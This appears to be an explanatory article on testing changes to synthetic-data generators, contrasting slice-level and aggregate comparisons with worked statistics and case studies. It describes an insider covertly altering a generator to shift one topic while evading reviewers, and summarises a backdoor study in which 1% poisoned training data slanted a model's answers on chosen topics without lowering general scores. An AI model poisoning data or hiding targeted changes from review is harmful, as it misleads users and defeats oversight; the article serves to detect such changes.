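# Slice-level versus aggregate comparison when testing changes to synthetic-data pipelines

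## What is compared when a synthetic-data generator changes?

Synthetic training data is text that developers generate with one language model and use to train another. Demand for training text has grown faster than the supply of good human writing. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) reports that developers now rely on synthetic text from pre-training, where a model learns from very large amounts of general text, through to the later tuning that teaches it to follow instructions. Users of NVIDIA's open-source framework NeMo Data Designer have generated about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with it, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026).

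Synthetic data can change a model's performance in one area while barely affecting related areas. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA's developers added synthetic questions and answers to a test model's training data, the model's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9, while its mathematics average rose only from 87.6 to 87.9.

The *generator* is the whole program that produces the text: the writing model, its prompts, the lists that feed the prompts, the filters and the settings. Developers keep editing it, and reviewers have to decide whether each edit is safe to adopt. They compare the *candidate version*, which is the generator with the proposed change, against the *baseline version*, which is the generator as they last approved it.

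### How a generator produces an item

A generator usually starts from seed lists of topics, personas (short descriptions of imagined users) and instruction types such as "explain" or "calculate". For each item, the program draws one entry from each list and inserts them into a prompt template, a fixed text with gaps. These entries are the item's *conditioning variables*. The writing model receives the completed prompt and produces an instruction and an answer, often in separate calls. A filter then discards weak items, and the rest become training data.

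*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on software agents that operate mobile phones, shows how much one variable can change the generated text. Its generator combines a phone function, a tier of instruction and one of eight personas. When the function is downloading a translation pack for offline use, the programmer persona yields "English offline pack. Download." and the senior-citizen persona yields a long, anxious plea about the internet cutting out.

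Greco and colleagues document in more detail a pipeline that produces text-to-SQL data, which trains a model to turn requests in ordinary language into database queries. The program first samples seven conditioning variables: industry, domain, SQL concept, difficulty, the kind of mess in the data, task type and linguistic style. A model then writes the request, an invented database and the query, with each stage building on the one before. The databases deliberately include complications such as irrelevant tables and dates stored as text. A rule-based validator then checks each query against the grammar of its SQL dialect (PostgreSQL, MySQL or SQLite), and five judge models score the item. The pipeline kept 96,500 of 300,000 candidate items.

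A *judge model* is a language model that scores generated items, usually against a written rubric. Because a judge may favour its own text, *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) always used a judge whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) differed from those of the model that wrote the answers.

The conditioning variables were meant to produce variety, because a model given a concrete topic and persona does not need a vague request to "be diverse". They are just as useful to a reviewer. In Greco and colleagues' framework they are ordinary columns of the dataset, so a developer can count how many items of each kind survived the filter and compare two versions one kind at a time.

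### Which changes come up for approval

Nearly every part of the program can change, but the wording of the prompt may matter most. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the same web text under different prompts, trained a small model on each result and averaged its scores over 12 benchmarks. Eight prompts from earlier work gave averages between 11.81 and 14.58, while ordinary curated web text gave 13.77, so the choice of prompt determined whether rewriting helped or hurt.

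The writing model can also be replaced, and the effect is hard to predict from a model's reputation. In the same experiments, a 1-billion-parameter writing model produced better training data than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family (15.31 against 14.76).

A small edit to a seed list can greatly change the set of combinations a generator uses. The generator in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) pairs every entry in a pool of AI behaviours with every entry in a pool of 100 document types, so adding one behaviour creates 100 new combinations.

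Developers set quite different filter thresholds. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers kept only items that a judge model scored 5 out of 5 on all five of its scales. The generator in *MiST* (2026), which makes cybersecurity data, drops items with an overall score below 8 out of 10. Moving a threshold by one point can change which items are kept, even when the writing model and its prompts stay the same.

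The sampling settings can also change, especially the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. One configuration that Greco and colleagues publish uses the same underlying model to write at temperature 0.9 and to criticise at 0.1.

Some changes to a generator never come up for approval. Many generators call a model that another company hosts, and Greco and colleagues warn that such services can change while the generator's specification stays the same. Because nobody has edited the generator, a review of edits would miss this kind of change, but a comparison of output can detect it.

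Even when a change is visible in the text of a prompt, reading it reveals little about its effect on the data. Greco and colleagues give the example of a template that asks for a certain type of answer for a certain audience. The generator uses the template for every item, so a new adjective in it can affect the entire dataset, and the effect depends on how the writing model responds to the adjective in each combination of labels. Reviewers cannot read all the output either, since the 300,000 text-to-SQL candidates would take 5,000 hours at one minute per item. The remaining option is to run both versions and measure a sample from each.

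### The differential test

*Differential testing* means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and examining how their outputs differ. The method comes from software engineering. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers, which translate C code into machine instructions. Nobody could say in advance what the right output was for millions of machine-written test programs, so McKeeman ran each test through several compilers. Engineers only had to look at the tests where one compiler disagreed with the others, since those disagreements were possible bugs.

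The most common form of differential testing today compares a program with its own older version, according to *N-Version Assessment and Enhancement of Generative AI* (2024). In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), Gulzar, Zhu and Han surveyed 117 engineers at Google and found that most ran a trusted "base" version and a modified "test" version on the same data, then used a tool to list the differences. The engineers valued the method for checking parts of a system that a change was supposed to leave alone, but they complained of noise.

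A difference between two outputs is not necessarily a fault. McKeeman pointed out that the C standard leaves some choices open, so two compilers can disagree and both be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same point about software fixes and treats unclear discrepancies as needing further inspection. With text, a difference is even less likely to be an error, because most instructions have many acceptable answers.

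Synthetic-data generators produce random output, which compilers mostly do not. Two runs of the same version on the same topic and persona will normally give different texts, so a line-by-line comparison would flag almost everything. Reviewers therefore have to compare scores over many items, and they need to know how much those scores vary when nothing has changed. They can measure this with a *same-version run*, which compares the baseline version with itself.

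Developers already measure how much scores vary when they repeat tests of finished models. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a team at the Allen Institute for AI evaluated 14 models three times each. Repeat scores typically varied by about 1.5 points on GPQA and by about 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point gain on GPQA could therefore easily be noise, but the same gain on MMLU is much less likely to be.

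The rule about equal inputs needs some care when the seed list itself changes. Reviewers can compare the two versions like for like on entries that appear in both lists. New entries have no counterpart in the baseline, so reviewers have to examine them on their own.

### Aggregate metrics, slices and chance

The simplest way to report a differential test is with an *aggregate metric*, one number computed over all generated items. The usual example is the mean quality score, and another is the fraction of items that pass the filter. An aggregate metric is easy to compute and to put in an approval form. But it treats the dataset as a single whole, which Lago and colleagues criticise in earlier work on the quality of synthetic text.

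A *slice* is a subset of the items defined by a stated property, such as all the SQLite items or all the items written for one persona. Its *slice share*, written w, is the fraction of all items that fall in it. The share has to be measured on the output, because the share in the seed list can be different. In the everyday-chat data of *AnthroDial* (2026), a project on human-like conversation, the category "daily chat" makes up 15 of 184 scenarios (8.15%) but only 440 of 7,774 training items (5.66%). Shares this small matter because a shift in a slice's mean changes the overall mean by only w times that shift.

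Some Google engineers were already using something close to slices to save resources. Of those Gulzar and colleagues surveyed, 49 ran their tests on all the available data and another 49 sampled by a simple rule, such as at random or the first 1%. The remaining 19 used special tools, some of which picked records to cover every possible value of each field. A random sample may miss a rare value entirely.

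A reviewer has to tell a real change from chance variation, whether the comparison covers one slice or the whole dataset. Suppose a reviewer draws 200 SQLite items from each version and a judge model scores them from 1 to 10. The mean score is 8.0 for the baseline version and 7.8 for the candidate. The *standard deviation*, roughly the typical distance of a single score from the mean, is 1.0 in both samples. The *slice shift*, written δ, is the difference between the two means in units of the standard deviation, which here is a fall of 0.2.

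Could luck explain it? Two samples from identical versions would also differ a little. With 200 independent items in each, the gap between their means has a standard deviation of its own:

1.0 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1

The observed gap is twice that. If the versions were identical, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would turn up in about 4.6% of such comparisons. That figure, 0.046, is the *p-value*. By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as a detection, but a reviewer who applies that limit to forty unchanged slices should expect about two false alarms. Because the p-value is calculated on the assumption that there was no change, it is not the probability that the change is harmless, though it is easy to misread that way.

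A test can also miss a real shift. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a shift of a stated size when the shift is present. In the example, a true shift of 0.3 standard deviations would produce a p-value below 0.05 about 85% of the time, a shift of 0.2 about 52%, and a shift of 0.1 about 17%. With 800 items from each version instead of 200, the power to detect a shift of 0.2 rises to 98%. A p-value above the limit is thus weak evidence of safety unless the reviewer also knows the power, which is very low for a slice with few items in the sample.

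### How a shift comes to be confined to one slice

Often the cause is an accident, and the way generators are built makes such accidents likely. In the pipeline behind *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, each instruction type has its own judge with its own rubric, so a careless edit to one rubric alters only that type's data. Filters that apply to everything can also have local effects. Greco and colleagues caution that rejecting low-scoring items raises average quality but can remove difficult, rare or dialect-specific cases. A stricter threshold might remove half of the SQLite items and almost none of the PostgreSQL ones, while raising the mean score of the remaining items. A new writing model can also be better overall but unintentionally worse in one language.

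The shift may also be deliberate. An *insider*, a person who uses authorised access to alter the generator covertly, might want the trained model to behave differently on one subject and normally everywhere else. A statistical test cannot distinguish a deliberate change from an accident because it shows only that the scores differ. To find out why, a person has to read the items and the edit history. Where an accidental shift falls does not depend on what reviewers check, but an insider may know which slices they examine and choose another.

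## Why does a change in one slice disappear from the average?

The mean score of a dataset is a weighted mean of its slice means. If the slices have shares w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and mean scores m₁, m₂ and so on, the overall mean is

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … 

Suppose the candidate version shifts the mean of one slice by δ standard deviations and leaves the other slices and all the shares alone. Every other term in the sum is then the same for both versions, so subtracting one overall mean from the other leaves

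change in M = wδ

Companies that test changes to their websites use the same formula. In an A/B test, one random group of users gets a new feature and another does not, but many users in both groups never reach the page where the feature appears. Deng and Hu (2015), in *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments*, describe multiplying the effect on the users who did reach the page by their share of all users, a step they call *dilution*. Some features they tested at Microsoft affected less than 0.1% of traffic. The formula holds only if the feature has no effect on other users, which engineers can check by analysing those users' data separately.

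Deng and Hu also warn that w must be the slice's weight in the metric, which can differ from its share of the items. In their example, a feature saves one user 100 milliseconds on one of two visits and another user 20 milliseconds on one of ten. Averaged over all their visits, the two users save 50 and 2 milliseconds, for a mean of 26. The usual shortcut multiplies the mean saving on affected visits (60) by the mean share of affected visits (30%) and gives 18. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an approval metric that averages the scores within each topic and then averages the topics, because a rare topic then weighs as much as a common one.

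### How large a sample does the average need?

With n items from each version and a score whose standard deviation is 1, the gap between the two sample means has a standard deviation of √(2/n). For a two-sided 5% test to have 80% power, the true gap must be about 2.80 times that: 1.96 to reach the 5% limit and another 0.84 to clear it four times out of five. Setting wδ equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of items needed per version:

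n ≈ 15.7/(wδ)²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a more general formula for comparing two language models, which reduces to this one when the two sets of scores are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

If a generator has 100 slices of equal size and a candidate version shifts one of them by 0.5 standard deviations, the overall mean shifts by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations. On a judge's scale with a standard deviation of 1.0, for example, a fall from 8.0 to 7.5 in one topic could lower the overall mean from 8.000 to 7.995. Detecting the change in the overall mean takes about 628,000 items per version, while a single test inside the affected slice takes about 63. The ratio is 10,000, or 1/w², where w is the slice's share of the items.

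A reviewer who can set the conditioning variables and generate items for that slice alone needs only 63 items and gets the whole of that saving. A reviewer who samples the output at random needs about 6,300 items to get 63 from the slice, so the saving is only a factor of 100.

With 6,300 items per version, the aggregate test has a power of about 6%, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. The slice test has 80% power on the same sample. The extra 6,237 items in the aggregate test lower its power because they add noise and no signal. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2018) shows for A/B tests at LinkedIn that including unaffected users always lowers the test statistic, which is the observed effect divided by its standard deviation. The proof assumes that the affected users vary no more among themselves than users in general do. In the 100-slice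 example, the expected statistic drops from 2.8 in the slice test to 0.28 in the aggregate test.

*Sharpening the Blur* (Press and Sajin, 2024) gives an example from the food-delivery company DoorDash. An engineer changes a button on the web checkout page and wants to detect a one-point rise in the share of users who order, which starts at 70%. That takes 33,600 users. If the data also include an equal number of app users, who never see the button, the rise shrinks to half a point. The test then needs 134,400 users, four times as many, although the app users only doubled the sample. In one of the company's real experiments, an effect that did not show up among 44.5 million users was clear among the 292,000 whom the change could affect.

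Better statistics on the aggregate help only a little. Pairing the two versions' scores by input removes some noise, since a hard input tends to lower both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that pairing cut the required sample by a median factor of 2.15. The same reduction would bring the aggregate test's 628,000 down to about 292,000. It would also shrink the slice test's 63, so the ratio between them would not change.

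Differences between topics can raise the required number of items again. If some topics always score higher than others, the average of a random sample also varies with its mix of topics. When the slice means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the aggregate test needs about 785,000 items per version, unless the reviewer fixes the number of items from each slice.

Even a reviewer who cares only about the overall mean can estimate the change in that mean more precisely by using the slice. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes how to do this in A/B tests, by estimating the effect on the affected users and multiplying it by their share. With 6,300 items per version, the direct estimate of the overall change has a standard deviation of 0.018, more than three times the true change of 0.005. The slice-based estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0018.

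This assumes that the reviewer knows which slice changed. Engineers running an A/B test usually know the equivalent, because their software records which users reached the new feature. The reviewer of a generator usually has to test all 100 slices and should expect about five false alarms. The simplest correction for this raises the requirement from 63 items per slice to about 150, or 15,000 per version, which is still far below the 628,000 needed for the aggregate comparison.

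### Shifts in opposite directions

With a large enough sample, a reviewer can detect a diluted shift in the average, but no sample size will reveal shifts that cancel out. If the candidate version raises one of the 100 slices by 0.5 and lowers another by 0.5, the overall mean stays the same, so even a reviewer who scored every item that both versions could produce would find identical averages.

Exact cancellation is probably rare. A candidate version is more likely to improve nearly every slice and damage one, because developers tend to propose changes they expect to improve the data. Suppose 99 slices gain 0.02 and one loses 0.5. The overall mean rises by 0.0148. A larger sample only makes the reviewer more confident that the candidate is better, which is true on average.

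Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found both gains and losses when they asked successive OpenAI models the same questions 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the score on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 points. The newer model was reliably better on 17% of the problems and reliably worse on 6%. Gains and losses can also nearly cancel, so that the total looks unchanged. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026), on predicting the next move in a dialogue, reports opposite effects in two subgroups of its test items, while one language model's overall accuracy changed by −0.011 (95% interval −0.033 to +0.011).

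### Changes in the mix of items

So far the shares have stayed fixed. They often do not, since a new filter or seed list can change how many items of each kind reach the training set, and the overall mean responds to that too. The total change then splits into two parts:

change in M = sum of (old share × change in slice mean) + sum of (change in share × new slice mean)

The first part is what would have happened if the mix had stayed the same, and the second comes from the change in the mix. Demographers call this kind of split a Kitagawa decomposition. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) distinguishes it from the Oaxaca–Blinder method. Researchers often confuse the two, but they give the same answer only in special circumstances.

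The two parts can have opposite signs. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) includes counts that fit a text-to-SQL generator well. Suppose a reviewer takes 80 items from each version, sorts them into simple and complex queries, and counts how many a strict judge accepts.

| | Simple queries | Complex queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
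| Candidate version | 36 of 60 (60%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |

The candidate is ten points worse on both simple and complex queries, yet ten points better overall. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The overall gain comes from a larger share of simple queries, which score higher than complex ones. At the old shares, the fall in the slice means lowers the average by 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 10 points. But the share of simple queries grew from 25% to 75%, which adds 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20 points.

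If the candidate had produced equal numbers of simple and complex queries, its overall rate would have been 40%, the same as the baseline's, even though both slices were ten points worse.

The same paradox can make the total fall even though every slice improves. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an online service's success rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%, although both of its data centres improve. The first centre goes from 40 successes in 50 requests to 45 in 50, and the second from 10 in 20 to 55 in 100. (The paper prints the first centre's second rate as 95%, but 45 out of 50 is 90%.) The total falls because the weaker second centre handles a much larger share of the requests than before. A reviewer who looked only at the total could reject a candidate that improved every slice.

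The size of each part depends partly on a convention. With Zhou and colleagues' counts, the formula above attributes a gain of 8.6 points to the improvement and a loss of 13.3 to the change in mix. Using the new shares in the first part and the old means in the second gives a gain of 6.7 and a loss of 11.4. Both pairs add up to the same fall of 4.8 points, but they differ because some of the change comes from the shares and means changing together. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) follows the first convention for business figures such as revenue. Zhou and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components could have changed. The choice matters little for approving a generator, as long as the reviewer uses the same convention each time and also looks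 at the slices.

A change in the mix of slices is also worth testing separately, because it alters the training data even when every slice mean stays the same. At LinkedIn, Chen and colleagues compare the number of users in each group of an experiment with the expected number. A reviewer can do the same with the number of items in each slice.

Their reason for doing so shows a risk in defining slices, which is that the change being tested can affect which slice an item falls into. In one LinkedIn experiment on people who were not actively looking for jobs, a better recommendation system led some of them to view more job pages. LinkedIn's classifier then counted them as active job seekers, which removed them from the experiment, and the remaining users in the two groups were no longer comparable. Similarly, if a reviewer sorts queries into simple and complex by reading the finished output,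 the candidate version may have turned complex queries into simple ones, so the two "simple" slices would contain different kinds of item. Conditioning variables avoid most of this problem because the program draws them before the model writes anything, though a filter can still change which items remain.

Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but the results separated by context showed significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the test questions were the same before and after training, each context's share of them cannot have changed, and dilution or cancellation is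 the likelier explanation. The distinction matters because recomputing the average with fixed shares corrects for a change in shares but not for dilution or cancellation.

### Changes that the score does not measure

A quality score can also stay level because it does not measure the property that changed. Imagine that one of the 100 slices contains advice on buying laptops, and that the candidate version recommends one manufacturer far more often than the baseline did. The answers are as fluent, complete and polite as before, so a judge model whose rubric covers those three qualities gives both versions a mean of 8.0, in that slice and everywhere else. Because δ is zero in every slice as well as in the aggregate, the sample-size formula has no finite answer and slicing does not reveal the change.

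Xu and Wu's data include a similar case. They scored the same answers to an instruction-following test in two ways. The strict scorer required the exact format the instruction asked for, while the loose one first removed surface formatting differences. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. A team that used only the loose scorer would have concluded that nothing had changed, which was true of the answers' content, but a program that needs the answers in a fixed format might well have failed.

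For the laptop advice, a reviewer could count how often each manufacturer appears. If the favoured manufacturer rises from 20% of the answers to 60%, about 20 items per version from that slice are enough to detect the increase with 80% power. The hard part is thinking of the right thing to count, and quality scores are only one possible measure.

### When the aggregate is the better test

Some changes affect every slice a little. A new writing model might make slightly more mistakes on all topics, or a higher temperature might make all the answers a little less accurate. Splitting the sample into slices reduces the statistical power to detect such changes.

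Suppose the candidate version lowers all 100 slices by 0.05 standard deviations. The overall mean also falls by 0.05, and by the formula, detecting that drop takes about 6,280 items per version. A test inside one slice needs the same 6,280 items from that slice alone, so testing every slice would take 628,000 per version. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example, with the two tests swapped.

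The table shows the power of each test when a reviewer has 6,300 items per version, 63 in each slice, and applies the 5% limit without correction.

| What the candidate version changes | Test on all items | Test within one affected slice |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, by 0.5 | 6% | 80% |
| One slice up by 0.5, another down by 0.5 | 5% | 80% |
| Ten slices, all by 0.5 in the same direction | 80% | 80% |
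| All 100 slices, by 0.05 in the same direction | 80% | 6% |

In the last row, the reviewer should expect about six slices to look changed, which is too close to the roughly five expected by chance alone to tell apart. After the simplest correction for 100 tests, the chance that any slice stands out is about 7%, compared with 80% for the aggregate.

In the third row the two tests are equally sensitive, although testing slice by slice gives the reviewer ten chances to find a problem and also shows where it is. As the shift spreads across more slices and gets smaller in each, the aggregate test becomes the more sensitive of the two. A reviewer seldom knows in advance which kind of change to expect, but both tests use the same 6,300 scored items, so running the second takes almost no extra work.

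## What have averages hidden in practice?

The dilution formula shows that a change in one slice can leave the overall average almost unchanged. Researchers and developers have documented this with real models and data, in a chatbot's choice of words, in upgrades to commercial models and in deliberately altered training data. A study of synthetic school records found a related fault. No one in these cases tested how reviewers approve changes to a generator, so the evidence is indirect.

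### A habit concentrated in one persona

In late 2025, ChatGPT began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could choose. Its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions.

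The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Its share of mentions was therefore 26.7 times its share of responses (66.7/2.5), compared with 0.34 times for everything else (33.3/97.5), so the word was about 78 times as common under the Nerdy persona as elsewhere. If the word appeared once in every 1,000 responses overall, a sample of 1,000 Nerdy responses would contain about 27 mentions. A random sample of 1,000 responses would contain one on average, and none 37% of the time.

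OpenAI discovered GPT-5.1's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins partly by luck. After the model launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

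The 175% figure is an aggregate across all of ChatGPT, so an average did reveal this change. But the check might not have included the word if the researcher hadn't asked for it. According to OpenAI, the habit, unlike other faults, did not show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

The team found the connection to the persona only with GPT-5.4, when a larger rise prompted a second analysis. They then looked at reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a reward signal scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They compared outputs for the same task with and without a creature word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

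The habit spread beyond the persona. The training process applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it. The habit could also spread through reused text, because developers often use outputs from one round of training as example answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate them. When the team searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, they found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also turned out to be tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

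This second route matters for synthetic data because a generator's writing model may pick up a habit under one persona and reproduce it under others. Removing the original persona is then not enough. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy persona, yet it used the words more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI then added an instruction against creature talk to Codex, its coding tool. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), Wired reported the instruction the day before OpenAI published its explanation.

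The account is a company's report on its own product, and its first comparison was of ordinary traffic before and after a launch. Users may have asked different things in the two periods, so the model may not account for all of the 175% rise. It is also unclear whether comparing personas before release would have caught the habit. OpenAI already had the only label needed for that comparison, but someone would still have had to think of counting mentions of goblins.

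### Upgrades that improve the score and worsen some answers

Model upgrades allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can put identical questions to both versions. The hard mathematics result described earlier, where a 7.3-point gain hid losses on 6% of the problems, is one of nine comparisons by Xu and Wu. They compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.4 with Sol. Each model answered 500 knowledge questions, 100 mathematics problems and 300 instruction-following tasks, with 50 attempts at each item.

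An item counted as reliably better or worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points. Xu and Wu tested significance with Fisher's exact test, which gives a p-value for the difference between two counts, and corrected for testing many items at once. An item that fell from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 40 out of 50 meets both conditions, with a p-value of about 0.001. An item that fell from 40 to 30 also loses 20 points, but its p-value of about 0.05 is not significant after the correction.

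| Upgrade | Test | Change in average (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
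| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

The average rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in each of those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items became reliably worse. A team that looked only at the average would have accepted all six changes. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 7.3 points with up to 8.3% of items regressing, but those two maxima come from different comparisons, and the one with 8.3% of items regressing gained 1.9 points.

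Xu and Wu ran a permutation check to see how many such changes chance alone would produce. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from the two versions, split them at random into two groups of 50 and repeated the whole classification. They did this 1,000 times. In every row of the table, at least 95% of the repetitions found no reliable change at all, so the percentages above are very unlikely to be noise. The check serves much the same purpose as a same-version run but needs no new answers. However, it cannot rule out a change in OpenAI's service during data collection. The researchers collected all of one model's answers before starting on the next, over about two weeks, so such a change would look like a difference between the models.

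The 50 repetitions were essential because, with one answer from each version, no single item can reach significance and the procedure finds none of the 457 reliable changes. Counting flips between single answers is a poor substitute. In a random draw of one answer per version, 175 item comparisons went from correct to incorrect, but only 87 of those were reliable regressions, and eight were items that had reliably improved. Reviewers who produce one output per input from each version of a generator likewise cannot establish a reliable change on any individual input, so they have to pool inputs into slices.

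These percentages describe single questions, however, and scattered regressions could cancel inside a slice just as they do in the total. Scores by subject on the knowledge test are closer to a slice-level comparison. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average rose by 2.3 points while medicine, with 57 of the 500 questions, fell by 3.2. That fall lowered the overall average by 0.114 × 3.2 = 0.36 points. Military science, with four questions, fell by 27.5 points and lowered the average by another 0.22. But these two subjects had the largest drops of the thirteen, and four questions are far too few to show anything about a subject, even though asking each one 50 times makes the result for those four precise.

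*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) provides better evidence on differences between subjects, though from much smaller models. Four open models each answered the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, with 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Llama 3.1 improved in every subject except physics, where it did worse on three questions for every two on which it did better. Qwen 3 improved in every subject except law, where five questions got worse for every four that improved. Someone who chose Llama 3.1 for physics because of its higher average would have chosen the worse model.

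Some of the movement that Cacioli reports was inevitable, because a question that the old version always answers correctly can only stay the same or get worse. This does not explain why physics got worse in one model family and law in the other. The item counts also need some caution. For Llama, the paper lists 321 improved and 270 deteriorated items, or 591 in total, but elsewhere gives a total of 426 changed items. For Qwen, the 254 deteriorations were fewer than the 299 allowed for chance in the study's own permutation check.

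Xu and Wu chose their three tests because the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed them. On material that a model nearly always gets right, the percentages would probably be lower. Xu and Wu also describe how averages misled OpenAI about usage. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said publicly that his team had looked at average and median usage before launching GPT-5.6 Sol and had missed cases in which usage was much higher.

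### Can anyone predict which answers will get worse?

If reviewers could predict the regressions, they could test only the items at risk. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict regressions for upgrades in four families of open models. They looked for *negative flips*, questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version did not. Their main analysis covers five upgrades and six tests of multiple-choice knowledge, mathematics and coding.

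Some of the signals Sheng and Lu tried come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as the difference in the probability they give the same text. Sheng and Lu scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen non-flip, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one multiple-choice test, the new model's confidence scored 0.82 to 0.85 when they already knew which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, the score dropped to between 0.59 and 0.63.

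No single signal worked best in every case. On harder mathematics and on coding, comparing versions often added information that confidence didn't provide, but how much this helped depended on the upgrade. Difficulty was also an unreliable guide. Low confidence in the old model identified flips fairly well on the same multiple-choice test (0.74 to 0.84) but hardly at all on HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks (0.44 to 0.64).

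Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. For one upgrade of Google's Gemma, a comparison signal caught 29.4% of the flips on HumanEval while confidence caught none, and accuracy rose by 1.8 points. For a Llama upgrade on another coding test, the comparison signal caught 30.8% of the flips and confidence caught 15.4%, but there was no clear net gain. Sending requests back to the old model also loses some answers that only the new one gets right.

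HumanEval had only 10 to 17 flips per upgrade, so the coding results are imprecise. The study also judged each question from a single answer, which Cacioli found misses 42% of the reliable changes in the Llama upgrade. Predicting flips may therefore be somewhat easier than these scores suggest. For now, a low-risk rating from a signal gives a reviewer little basis for skipping a slice.

### A change planted in one topic

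The clearest demonstration of a change confined to one topic was deliberate and used models that are now old. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) replaced 520 of about 52,000 synthetic instruction-answer pairs, or 1%, with examples on one topic whose answers had a negative slant. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result, then had GPT-4 score the quality of its answers from 1 to 10, both on 218 general instructions and on 200 instructions about the topic. They ran the experiment for three topics.

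| Topic | General quality | Quality on the topic | Negative answers on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.3 → 5.3 | 0% → 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 5.1 → 5.0 | 7.0 → 4.4 | 6% → 72% |
| Abortion | 5.1 → 5.2 | 7.4 → 6.4 | 10% → 32% |

The general scores would not have raised concern. Control models trained on the same topic instructions with ordinary answers scored between 5.1 and 5.3.

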